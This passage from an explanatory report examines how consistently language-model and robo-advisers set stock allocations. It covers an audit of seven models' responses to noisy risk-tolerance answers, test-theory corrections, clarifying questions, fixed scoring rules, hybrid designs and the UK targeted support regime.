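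Both correlations are low for a measurement used to decide where someone's savings go. Researchers may regard a correlation of 0.8 as evidence that a measure is reliable, usually when people repeat it after one or two weeks, according to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*. Longer gaps lower the figure. Replacing the question with a gambling game would probably not help. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents and found that people's descriptions of themselves were more stable than their behaviour in experimental tasks.

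### Seven models, 800 households

Each model received a household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and risk answer, and recommended a percentage to hold in stocks. Each household had two profiles, one with its 2007 risk answer and one with its 2009 answer. All the other facts stayed at their 2007 values. The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

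| Model | Same prompt sent twice | 2007 answer replaced by 2009 answer | Same, only households whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

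The middle column is an average across all households, including those that gave the same answer both times. Depending on the model, the recommended share changed by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of households. Gemini 3.8 Flash would be the most consistent model in a test of repeated prompts, but its advice changed the most when a household's answer changed.

The crisis doesn't explain the result, because the ratings from the Basel–Berlin study, six months apart, moved the advice by 11.2 to 17.7 points.

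In the response curves described earlier, each extra point on the 0–10 scale raised the recommended stock share by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A client who answered 10 got 48 to 72 percentage points more in stocks than the same client answering 0. Among real households with similar facts, one extra point on the scale goes with only 0.9 percentage points more in stocks.

That comparison is a weak argument against the models, because households often leave their investments alone for years and good advice might well differ from what they do without it. A comparison with human advisers is more relevant. Bakshi and colleagues cite a finding by Rumpf and co-authors that one language model responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as professional and lay advisers did. But human advisers may respond too little to it, as the Canadian study of nearly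 identical portfolios suggests.

### How far should the advice move?

Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of imperfect measurements, gives the weight an adviser should put on a client's answer. The weight lies between zero, which would be right if the answer were pure noise, and one, which would be right if it measured the client's attitude perfectly.

In a simple model, a client's answer is *x* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is her true attitude and *e* is noise. The reliability *ρ* is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from their attitudes. If attitudes stay the same between two interviews and the noise is independent each time, the correlation between the answers equals *ρ*. A correlation of 0.47 would then mean that 47% of the variance comes from attitudes and 53% from noise.

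The adviser also knows the client's age, wealth and other facts, which predict part of her answer. In the American survey they predicted 21 of the 100 units. The calculation assumes that noise is unrelated to these facts, so all 21 units reflect attitude. Attitude accounts for 47 units in total, which leaves 26 (47 − 21) among the 79 that the facts can't predict. When a client's answer differs from what these facts predict, the adviser should therefore move about a third of the way (26/79) from that prediction towards her answer.

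To write this as a formula, let *m* be the answer that the facts predict, and *R*² the share of the variation in answers that they explain. The best estimate of the client's attitude is

*t̂* = *m* + *λ*(*x* − *m*)

The weight *λ* is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of *t* − *m* from *x* − *m*:

*λ* = cov(*t* − *m*, *x* − *m*) / var(*x* − *m*)

Since *x* − *m* equals (*t* − *m*) + *e*, and the noise is unrelated to both *t* and *m*, the covariance is just the variance of *t* − *m*. This gives

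*λ* = [var(*t*) − var(*m*)] / [var(*x*) − var(*m*)] = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Suppose the facts about a client predict that she will choose level 2, but she ticks level 3. The adviser should treat her as level 2.33, a third of the way from the prediction to her answer. If she ticks level 2 the next time, the adviser's estimate falls by only a third of a level. GPT-6.1 Sol moves its advice by about 27 points per level, so with this discount it would move by about 9.

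This calculation uses the model's own view of how much attitude should matter. To investigate that view, Bakshi and colleagues told each model that answers to the risk question are very reliable and that almost everyone gives the same answer when asked again. If a model normally discounts the answer as the formula recommends, it should respond only about a third as strongly without this note as with it. Five of the seven models responded 96% to 100% as strongly. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%, so these two may discount the answer a little.

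The researchers then calculated how far each model's advice would have moved if the model had responded to the discounted answer the way it responded under the note. The actual swings were 2.4 times as large for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and up to 3.3 times as large for Mistral Large 4.

### How solid is the excess?

The swings themselves are direct measurements. The claim that they are too large needs five assumptions:

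1. The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
2. The noise is also unrelated to the other facts in the profile.
3. The model's advice follows a straight line in the answer and the facts.
4. The correlation between the two interviews measures the answer's reliability.
5. When told that the answer is very reliable, the model responds to it as it would to the client's true attitude.

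These assumptions cannot all be exactly true. A person whose real attitude matches the most cautious answer can only err towards boldness, so the noise must depend on the attitude to some extent. Advice also stops rising near the top of the risk scale, so the straight line is an approximation. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the calculation, treating the four answers as bands on a continuous scale, which raised the weight from 0.33 to 0.40 and lowered the excess to between 2.0 and 2.7.

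Nobody can verify the last assumption from the models' replies. The estimate of the excess is too high if a model discounts the answer in every prompt, regardless of the note, and too low if the model treats the note as a request to follow the answer more closely than it otherwise would.

The reliability of the answer makes the biggest difference. If some people's attitudes really changed between 2007 and 2009, the correlation of 0.47 understates how well the answer measured their attitude at the time. This table shows what happens at higher values. (The weights follow from the formula with *R*² fixed at 0.21.)

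| Assumed reliability | Basis | Weight *λ* | Excess, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Excess, other six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Two-year American retest | 0.33 | 2.4 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 | Six-month Basel–Berlin retest | 0.46 | 1.8 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 | Average for self-rated risk measures in the Basel–Berlin study | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | Higher than any single-question retest known to the researchers | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

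At a reliability of 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5's changes in advice are statistically compatible with the right amount, while the other six models still change their advice too much. The rows for 0.57 and 0.68 are probably the fairest, since attitudes have less time to change in six months. They also imply that most of the changes in the American survey were noise. The variance of the change between two answers is proportional to one minus their correlation, so noise accounts for (1 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.47), or about 80%, of that variance if the short-term reliability is 0.57, and about 60% if it is 0.68. On this reading, most models react roughly twice as strongly as they should by their own standards. However, the calculation applies reliability figures from a small European sample to American households.

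### Younger clients see larger swings

Averaged over the seven models, the swing was 20.4 points for clients under 40, 13.6 for those aged 40 to 59 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often (53%, compared with 34% of the oldest group), and the models also moved their advice further for each point of change. Each additional point on the 0–10 scale raised the recommended share of stocks by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and 5.2 for those aged 60 and over. Even at the boldest answer, 10, the models recommended about 55% stocks to the oldest group, compared with 85% to the youngest, so advice to older clients has less room to change.

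Recommending more stocks to a 30-year-old is easy to defend, but her age doesn't justify giving her less stable advice. The frequent changes in young people's answers suggest that those answers should count for less, unless young people's attitudes really do change more often.

When the researchers varied the answer and kept a household's facts fixed, the models responded about equally strongly in all three wealth groups. The poorest third of households still had a larger average swing than the richest third, 17.1 points compared with 11.2. This seems to reflect their ages and which answers they changed. The poorer households were younger, with a median age of 40 compared with 55 for the richest. The most cautious answer, which gives a client almost no stocks, was involved in 62% of their changes, compared with 39% for the richest third.

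Without accounting for other characteristics, ten times as much wealth is associated with a swing 2.2 points smaller. When Bakshi and colleagues compared households of similar age, income and education, the difference shrank to 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 points larger to 2.4 points smaller. The interval includes both zero and the original 2.2-point difference, so a separate effect of wealth is possible but not established. The effect of age remained, with swings 2.5 points smaller for each additional decade. The audit left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so it can't show how the models treat the poorest clients.

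### Warning the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that answers to this question are not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later.

The note reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but by only 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, with its swing on the 200 households in this test falling from 11.2 points to 5.2, close to the formula's 4.6. For both Claude models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Mistral Large 4, the swing also clearly fell relative to the spread of advice across clients. These four were relying on other facts, mostly age, rather than simply giving everyone more similar portfolios. In Mistral's advice, the part of the spread due to age rose from 8 to 16 points, while the part due to the client's financial assets hardly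 changed.

The problem is that clients who had refused to take any financial risk now got 22% stocks on average, up from 4%. The stock share fell by 6 to 8 points for clients who gave the two boldest answers. The formula would move each client towards the attitude that her own facts predict, and would change the average recommended stock share by only about 2 points. The models instead moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. Because cautious answers are common, this raised the average share by 3.1 to 8.8 points for six models.

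The note was also less effective when the model knew little else about the client. The Basel–Berlin profiles leave out wealth and give only a fixed age band. With these profiles, the note did not reduce the swing relative to the spread for any model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised its average recommendation by 16 points. A firm that wants to discount the answer would do better to calculate the discounted score in ordinary software and give that to the model, because staff can then check the arithmetic.

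### More questions about money

The adviser may need more information about the client's attitude. The Basel–Berlin participants had also rated how likely they would be to put 10% of their income in a growth fund, 5% in a conservative stock and 10% in government bonds. Adding these three ratings to the profile reduced the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models.

But the differences between clients shrank about as much. For six of the seven models, the ratio of swing to spread did not change detectably. Average advice also fell by 5.8 to 12.1 points, so the extra questions mainly made the models more cautious. This isn't evidence against longer questionnaires in general, because the three items ask about particular products, and someone can dislike growth funds for reasons other than fear of losses.

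### Averaging several answers

A better questionnaire would ask about the same attitude several times in different ways and average the answers. As with an adviser's repeated answers, averaging *n* answers divides the noise by *n*. If each has the same reliability *ρ* and its own independent noise, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

*ρ*ₙ = *nρ* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

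For three answers, each with a reliability of 0.47, this is 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 1.41/1.94, or 0.73. Getting above 0.8 would take five answers.

If the adviser averages three of the client's answers, it could reasonably give the client's attitude more weight. Of the earlier 100 units of variation, 26 reflect attitude that the facts can't predict and 53 are noise. Averaging reduces the noise to about 18 units, so the weight on the client's stated attitude almost doubles, from 0.33 to 26/(26 + 18), or about 0.6. The advice would still be steadier than it is when current models follow a single answer.

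Bakshi and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. The white paper *The intertemporal persistence of Risk Tolerance Scores* provides a hint that longer tests give steadier scores. People's first scores on a risk tolerance test explained more than 60% of the variation in their retest scores. If the first score alone explained that much, the correlation between the two scores was at least 0.77.

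Averaging works best when the noise in each answer is independent, and that condition is difficult to meet. If a client answers all three questions on the afternoon of a market crash, the same bad mood affects every answer, and averaging can't remove it. Answers from different months have less of this problem, so Bakshi and colleagues suggest averaging a returning client's past answers, which the adviser would have to store. This makes the advice slower to reflect a real change in the client's views. If a client answered 1 twice and now firmly means 3, the average is 1.67.

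### Asking the client

A human adviser who noticed a changed answer would probably ask about it. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with the three scripted scenarios described earlier, in which the client repeats her previous answer, changes it by mistake, or changes it deliberately. They fixed the scripts, the pass marks and the analysis code before collecting any responses.

In each conversation the adviser had the previous answer and asked which statement best described the client's attitude now. It also asked whether any difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. These are the averages over seven models and 200 households:

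| Condition | Unwanted swing after a mistake | Response to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Advice given at once, with the warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Advice after the question and reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |
| Question and reply included in a single prompt | 2.0 points | 36.2 points |

(The swings in the first row are larger than in the main audit because every client's answer moved by one level here, while most real households repeated theirs.)

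The warning reduced both numbers by about half, because the model still couldn't distinguish a mistake from a real change until the client replied. The 1.9 points that remained after the reply are similar to the variation from sending the same prompt twice, which was 1.1 to 4.3 points in this test. Putting the question and reply in a single prompt worked nearly as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the information. All seven models passed the tests for steadiness and responsiveness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed a third test because it recommended 2.8 points less to clients who had confirmed their old answer.

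This is a best case. In the mistake scenario, the scripted client tells the adviser that she misunderstood the statements, that her preference has not changed, and which statement still describes it. Any competent reader would ignore the mistaken answer. No scripted client replied that she wasn't sure, although uncertainty is one of the explanations offered in the question and must be a common one. The adviser also didn't have to detect the discrepancy or generate the question itself.

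AI advisers do less well in conversations with real people. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people, each of whom played investors described in short texts. An adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now dated model, interviewed them about their preferences. It captured 70% of the preferences in the texts, while a human expert captured 85%. For a risk-taking investor who looked for undervalued companies, the model captured 53%, barely better than chance, and the expert 89%.

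Both the participants and the model contributed to the errors. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks. The model sometimes recorded preferences that the participant had not expressed, particularly when the participant was unsure or contradicted an earlier statement, which is when a clarifying question is supposed to help.

The participants then discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them. When the model had captured most of their preferences, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.48 with an expert's ranking. When it hadn't, the correlation was −0.23, worse than the 0.11 for an adviser that knew nothing about the client. Some of this gap may come from the participants, since a person who misunderstood the investor's description would explain it badly and rank the stocks badly. But they didn't notice the difference. When asked whether the adviser understood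 their needs, they rated the personalised version 5.7 out of 7 and the version without personal information 5.8.

### How often should an adviser ask?

Asking a client about risk more often can make an adviser's picture of her less accurate. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a robo-adviser that checks a client's risk profile at intervals. If it rarely asks, the profile goes out of date, but if it asks constantly, it picks up her reactions to recent market movements, which would average out over a longer period. In the model, the frequency that best captures a client's true attitude is lower for clients who overreact more and higher for those whose circumstances change quickly.

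Robo-advisers have used rules of this kind. In a blog post from around 2014, Wealthfront said it limited clients to one change of risk score per month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to find another manager. According to Stash's *Changing Your Risk Level*, clients should update their risk level only after a meaningful shift in their life or finances, not because of short-term optimism or fear. Such limits reduce the number of swings but not their size. A client who ticks the wrong box may also have to wait a month to correct it.

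Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, propose having the client react to a series of possible investments instead of answering the question. The robo-adviser describes an investment's likely gains and losses, the client scores it, and the system updates its estimate of her attitude to risk before suggesting another, so no single score decides the portfolio. They prove that, for a particular mathematical form of risk preference, the chance that the client accepts a recommendation approaches certainty as the exchanges continue, even when the scores contain errors. The result is theoretical, and the method has not yet been tested with clients. Acceptance also doesn't prove that the advice fits, because the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues shows that people can be satisfied with an adviser that doesn't know them.

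### When does a correction override the client?

Software can often estimate a client's capacity for risk better than she can, because it can calculate how a loss would affect her plans. But her willingness to take risk is for her to state. Bakshi and colleagues point out that an AI adviser that adjusts her answer towards what her age and wealth predict is treating the answer as a poor measurement of something it can estimate better.

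The move from 4% to 22% stocks corrects a client's answer if she misread the question, but overrides it if she would lie awake over any loss. Getting this wrong can be expensive either way. With the steady returns assumed earlier, $100,000 grows over 20 years to about $181,000 with no stocks and $214,000 with 22%, so a client who ticked the wrong box ends up with about $33,000 less if the adviser takes her at her word. A client who meant her answer may sell in the first bad year if the adviser overrides it.

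The formula can't settle this, and its estimates depend on which facts the adviser includes. Adding gender might improve the prediction, for example, but then a woman and a man who both tick "substantial risk" would get different estimates. A firm that discounts stated preferences should therefore include only facts it would be willing to name as reasons for the advice.

Some firms overrule clients in one direction only. One version of Revolut's *Change my portfolio and risk level in Robo-Advisor account* says clients may switch to a portfolio with less risk than the firm recommended, but not to one with more. Another version of the page has no such restriction. Under a one-way rule, the firm doesn't overrule a client who wants no risk. The rule can be justified because a large loss may force her to change her plans immediately, while excessive caution costs her money slowly, though over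 thirty years it can cost her just as much.

Capponi and colleagues give a reason to go against even a client's genuine preference. People tend to want fewer stocks in a recession, when the expected reward for holding them is higher. In their model, a client who sells at such times gets a lower return for the risk she takes, and they suggest keeping the same mix through good and bad years as a compromise. But their reason is based on the portfolio's performance. A client who has lost her job may want less risk because she is less able to absorb losses, and the adviser needs to find that out before holding her to the old plan.

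An adviser can avoid much of the conflict by telling the client what it would otherwise do silently. It could explain that her answer implies holding no stocks, that people with similar finances usually accept some risk, and what each choice might cost her. If she then confirms her answer, the adviser has much less reason to treat it as noise. It should then stop asking for a while, because a client who has to defend the same answer every month may eventually give in.

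## Do fixed decision rules make advice consistent?

After a client confirms her answers, the adviser has to turn them into a portfolio. A language model may do this differently each time. A decision rule, meaning an explicit and fixed mapping from the client's facts to a recommendation, guarantees repeat consistency for this step. But similar clients can still get quite different portfolios, and if a language model collects the facts, it may pass the wrong ones to the rule.

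### From questionnaire to portfolio

Feng and colleagues say robo-advisers are consistent because transparent rules replace an individual adviser's judgement. A typical robo-adviser adds up points for the client's questionnaire answers, uses the total to place her in a risk band, and looks up the model portfolio for that band. Questionnaires differ between firms, and the one used here is invented. The answers are those of the 45-year-old from the earlier examples.

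| Question | Her answer | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until she needs the money (1 point each) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Willingness to take risk (cautious 0, moderate 15, bold 30) | Moderate | 15 | 30 |
| Months of expenses held in cash (1 point each) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Security of her income (low 0, medium 10, high 20) | Medium | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 50 | 100 |

The firm groups clients into five bands by score. Clients who score below 20 get 20% stocks, and the share rises by 20 percentage points with each band, up to 100% for scores of 80 or more. A client who scores 50 is in the third band and gets 60%.

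If she gives the same answers next month, she will get 60% again. Her neighbour will also get 60% if he gives those answers, whichever football club he supports, because the form has no question about football. A chat assistant can't guarantee this consistency. But the form also leaves out pensions and credit card debt, so the rule will recommend 60% even to a client who should first pay off a card at 20% interest.

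### Clients on either side of a line

Two other clients give the same answers as the 45-year-old, except that one needs the money in 29 years and the other in 30. They score 59 and 60, so the first gets 60% stocks and the second 80%. Repeat consistency is perfect, because each client would get the same recommendation every time they asked, but with $100,000 portfolios, the second client would hold $20,000 more in stocks because of a one-year difference in their plans. A client who scores 40, however, gets the same portfolio as the one who scores 59.

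The firm can avoid both problems by replacing the bands with a formula. If each model portfolio suits a client near the middle of its band, a straight line through those middles gives

stock share (%) = score + 10, up to a maximum of 100

| Score | Stocks with bands | Stocks with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 59 | 60% | 69% |
| 60 | 80% | 70% |
| 79 | 80% | 89% |

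The formula also satisfies the condition for similar clients from the first section. The weights used there allowed a difference of 1 percentage point for each year of horizon and 15 points for each step of risk tolerance, and the formula produces exactly those differences. The bands exceed the limit by 19 points for the clients who score 59 and 60.

On average, though, advice changes as much with the formula as with the bands. Suppose a client's score changes by 3 points between sessions because she estimates her cash savings differently. The bands are 20 points wide, so away from the ends of the scale, about 3 in 20 such clients will cross a boundary and see a change of 20 percentage points, while the others see none. The average change is 3 percentage points. With the formula, every client sees a change of 3 percentage points. The formula is still better, because hardly anyone needs to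 worry about a change that small, but a tester who reported only the average change would see no improvement.

For returning clients, the firm could leave a portfolio alone until the formula's result differs from it by more than 5 points. This would remove most of the small changes. But two clients with identical answers today could then hold portfolios up to 10 points apart, because they started with different portfolios.

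Bands are practical for firms because five portfolios are easier to check and explain than ninety. Rounding the formula's result to the nearest 5% is a reasonable compromise. Some jumps are also justified. American savers can generally withdraw money from a retirement account without a penalty from age 59½, so advice about withdrawals should differ between a client of 59 and a client of 60.

#### Points that cancel out

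Another client needs her money in two years, calls herself bold, and has five months of expenses in cash and a very secure job. She scores 2 + 30 + 5 + 20 = 57, and the formula recommends 67% stocks. She and every client who gives the same answers will get that recommendation every time, but it is bad advice for money she needs so soon. Because the formula adds the scores together, her willingness to take risk makes up for her inability to wait out a loss.

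The firm could add a ceiling of 5% stocks for each year until the client needs the money, and recommend whichever figure is lower. This client would then get 10%, while the 45-year-old would still get 60%. The ceiling rises by only 5 points a year, so it doesn't create a new cliff, but it does exceed the limit of 1 point per year. Whoever sets the limit would have to give each year more weight when the horizon is short. That seems right, because the difference between two years and three matters more to an investor than the difference between 22 and 23.

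### Two firms, two rules

Each firm writes its own rule, so a client can still get different advice from different robo-advisers. FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (2016) compared the portfolios that seven robo-advisers recommended to a hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement. The share in stocks ranged from 51% to 90%. The comparison is ten years old, and those firms have probably changed their portfolios since, but the reasons for such gaps remain.

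Besides asking different questions and weighting the answers differently, firms make different assumptions about markets. In the simplest version of the standard method for balancing risk against return, the client chooses between stocks and a safe asset, and the best share in stocks is

*w* = *μ* / (*γσ*²)

Here *μ* is the extra yearly return that the firm expects from stocks, *σ* is their volatility, and *γ* measures how much the client dislikes risk. If a client has *γ* = 2 and stocks have a volatility of 18%, a firm that expects an extra return of 4% will recommend 0.04 / (2 × 0.18²), or 62% stocks. A firm that expects 5% will recommend 77%.

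Nobody can estimate the extra return precisely enough to settle which firm is right. Even with 50 years of data, if yearly returns have a volatility of 18%, their average has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points (18/√50). If one firm raises its estimate from 4% to 5% after a good year for stocks, the recommendation for its returning clients will also rise by 15 points, even though their circumstances haven't changed and the revision is well within the margin of error. A firm that wants to give consistent advice across sessions therefore has to fix its market assumptions as well as its formula, and change them only for a reason it can state.

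### Letting a language model fill in the form

In the hybrid advisers described earlier, the language model can enter the client's facts into a form, and ordinary software then applies the rule to them. The model's questions, the facts it records and its explanation of the recommendation can still vary.

Recording is the most dangerous step, because small error rates add up. Suppose the form has ten fields and the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time, independently. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so around 18% of sessions contain at least one error. If a client comes back once with the same facts, the chance of an error in at least one of her two forms is 33%.

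Some errors change the advice more than others. If the model records four months of cash instead of five, the formula lowers the stock share by 1 point. If it records "bold" for a client who said she was cautious, the share rises by 30 points. With bands, most small errors have no effect but a few change the share by 20 points, and neither design helps with large errors.

The remedy is to show the client the completed form before the software applies the rule. If she catches four errors out of five, the error rate per field falls from 2% to 0.4%, and about 4% of sessions still contain an error. She will probably catch fewer if she just clicks "confirm", since participants in the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues seemed not to notice when the adviser had misunderstood them. A client is more likely to notice a mistake if the adviser asks separately about the most important facts and says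 what depends on them: "You need this money in 2 years, so I would keep stocks to 10%. Is 2 years right?"

The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If the model always mistakes take-home pay for pay before tax, it will fill in the form the same way every time, and repeated sessions won't reveal the mistake.

A hybrid also offers some protection when the client objects to a recommendation. If the language model can't alter the percentage directly, an objection that adds no new facts should leave the form, and therefore the result, unchanged. But pressure could still affect the result indirectly, because the model might reclassify a nervous client as "cautious" on the form. The client therefore also needs to confirm any change made to the form after she has seen the recommendation.

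The software should insert the percentage into the explanation, so that the model can't miscopy it. It should also give the model a list of the facts that produced the figure. Otherwise the model may write a convincing paragraph about the client's debts when the form has no field for debts.

### Do rules beat judgement?

A fixed rule may be more consistent than a person or a language model and still give worse advice, but there is classic evidence from psychology that it doesn't have to. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores that imitated that person's judgements as closely as possible. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual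 diagnoses, and the weighted sums averaged 0.31.

It seems odd that a copy could do better than the original. The explanation is that the formula copies the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores but leaves out the variation from one case to the next. If that variation is pure noise, then

accuracy of the judge = *R* × accuracy of the formula

where *R* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula's, and both accuracies are correlations with the truth. With *R* = 0.8 and a formula that reaches 0.50, the judge reaches only 0.40. In this case consistency directly improves accuracy, because the judge and the formula follow the same policy and only one of them follows it every time.

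In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes went further and showed that a formula's weights hardly need to be right. Judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas that imitated the judges reached 0.50, and a formula that put every fact on the same scale and weighted them equally reached 0.60. People still had to choose the facts and know whether each one predicted higher or lower grades.

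The same method would work on a language model. Ross and Lo built a surrogate that imitates GPT-4o, and a firm could use it as its adviser to get much the same advice without the noise and at lower cost. But imitation removes only a judge's random errors, not the systematic ones, so the surrogate would still rely heavily on the client's stated risk tolerance, as GPT-4o does.

These results apply to investment advice only with some caution, because Goldberg and Dawes could check the formulas against diagnoses and grades, but nobody can look up the correct share of stocks in a client's portfolio.

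Formulas also miss rare facts. Paul Meehl's example, from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), is a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. It may be very accurate, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, a client might have a serious illness, or a pension from an employer that is about to go bankrupt, and no questionnaire can ask about every such fact.

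A person or a language model can overrule the formula when it misses something important, but this can do more harm than good if they do it too freely. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clients have an important fact that the form doesn't cover. A reviewer spots 8 of them, but also changes the advice for 5% of the other 990, for reasons that seemed good at the time. About 50 of the 58 changes are unnecessary, and each of those means that a client gets different advice from others like her. This might be worth it if the 8 would otherwise have lost their homes. For smaller harms, the firm would do better to write down which facts justify an exception and have the reviewer look only for those.

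### A fixed rule against language models

*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of adviser directly, using simulated investors. The investors were language-model agents with memories, moods and conflicting motives. Each day they decided whether to buy, sell, hold or consult their adviser. The 27 types of investor combined three risk profiles, three levels of financial knowledge and three levels of wealth. The researchers tuned the agents' behaviour to match aggregate data on 7,199 real users. Prices came from about 2,000 Chinese funds between February 2021 and January 2026.

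Each adviser advised the same investors in the same market five times. One adviser, the personalised rule, received the same information about each investor as the language models but based its guidance on fixed rules about suitability and risk. The investor score compares investors' returns and risk control with those of the same investors without an adviser. For the content score, another language model assessed how accurate and personal the messages were.

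| Adviser | Investor score | Content score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information only | 61.0 | 15.4 | 54.0 |
| General rules of prudence | 60.5 | 20.8 | 54.1 |
| Personalised rule | 64.9 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.1 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Fin-R1 (a finance model) | 58.7 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| FinGPT-MT (a finance model) | 58.9 | 41.7 | 55.6 |

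(The total also includes a score for business value, which hardly differed between advisers.)

The personalised rule did best for investors. Its lead was small, at less than a point, and the comparison gives no margin of error. The general rules of prudence, which were not tailored to the individual investor, did no better than neutral information. So the benefit came from fitting the guidance to the client, and fixed rules alone were not enough.

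The three general models had higher total scores than the personalised rule because of their content scores. The published figures imply that the total gives 70% of the weight to the investor score, 20% to business value and 10% to content. DeepSeek scored about half a point lower than the rule on the investor score and about two and a half points higher on content.

That pattern is an argument for hybrids that combine a rule with a language model, since the rule decided at least as well and the language models explained much better. An adviser with the rule's investor and business scores and DeepSeek's content score would have totaled about 63.6, the highest in the table. But Gong and colleagues didn't test such an adviser, and its actual total might differ, because the wording of a message affects what the simulated investors do next.

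The comparison also doesn't measure whether the same investor would get the same guidance twice. A useful test of a hybrid would run each scripted client through the whole interview 20 times and record the completed form and final recommendation each time. The tester could then apply the rule to the correct form to see how much of the variation comes from the interview. Choukhmane and colleagues similarly separated written advice from its conversion into numbers. Without such a test, the case for hybrids is based mostly on the logic of their design.

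### Guidelines in the prompt

In medicine, developers use a weaker version of a fixed rule. They give the language model the relevant treatment guideline and ask it to follow that guideline, but the model still makes the decision. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the guidelines for passages relevant to the case and adds them to the prompt. A structured prompt sets out the patient's facts under fixed headings.

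*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that compared language models mostly with tumour boards, where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Studies that used structured prompts or retrieval reported better results than those that simply asked the question. In one, adding American cancer guidelines raised Claude 2's accuracy from 86% to 89%. GPT-4 was 78% accurate in the same study. In another, GPT-4o with a structured prompt and the hospital's own protocols agreed with the specialists in up to 93.9% of breast cancer cases.

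These findings all concern accuracy. Only nine of the 31 studies asked the same question more than once, and the review describes repeat results from two of them. ChatGPT gave fully consistent answers for only 32% of cases in a study of 362 breast cancer patients, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 100% of head and neck cancer cases. The studies used different models and patients, so comparing them can't show whether guidelines or structured prompts make a model more consistent.

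Fixed decision rules would plausibly make advice consistent in routine cases, where the guideline names one treatment and the model only has to find it. Where the guideline leaves the choice open, the model has to use its own judgement. The review found the weakest results in rare and complicated cases. For example, GPT-4 agreed with experts on clear cases of brain cancer but tended to recommend too much treatment in borderline ones. The search can also vary, since a reworded question may bring up a different passage.

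The studies also show a benefit and a drawback of using a form. When researchers gave the model an unstructured account of a breast cancer patient, it could miss that the account didn't say whether she had been through menopause, which affects her treatment. A form with a field for menopause would have made the gap obvious. But in another study, the model's advice differed from the specialists' because the structured prompt left out things they knew, such as the patient's frailty, which played the same role as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

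### One suggestion for a whole group

British regulators have created a legal category for something close to a decision rule. Targeted support lets firms make a ready-made suggestion about pensions or investments to a group of consumers with common characteristics, without assessing each person individually. Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* places it between general guidance and full regulated advice. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), estimates that the existing markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. According to the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025), its board made the final rules on 26 February 2026, firms could apply for permission from 2 March, and the regime started on 6 April. LBC's *Customers 'to get more support to make informed decisions about their money'* reports that nineteen firms had permission by December.

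Under the FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026), a firm first defines a consumer segment, which is a group of people in the same situation who, where relevant, share certain characteristics. To belong to the segment, a client must have all of its *including* characteristics and none of its *excluding* characteristics. The firm then chooses a single suggestion for the segment, which must be suitable for a person who belongs to it. In any one situation, a person can fit only one segment.

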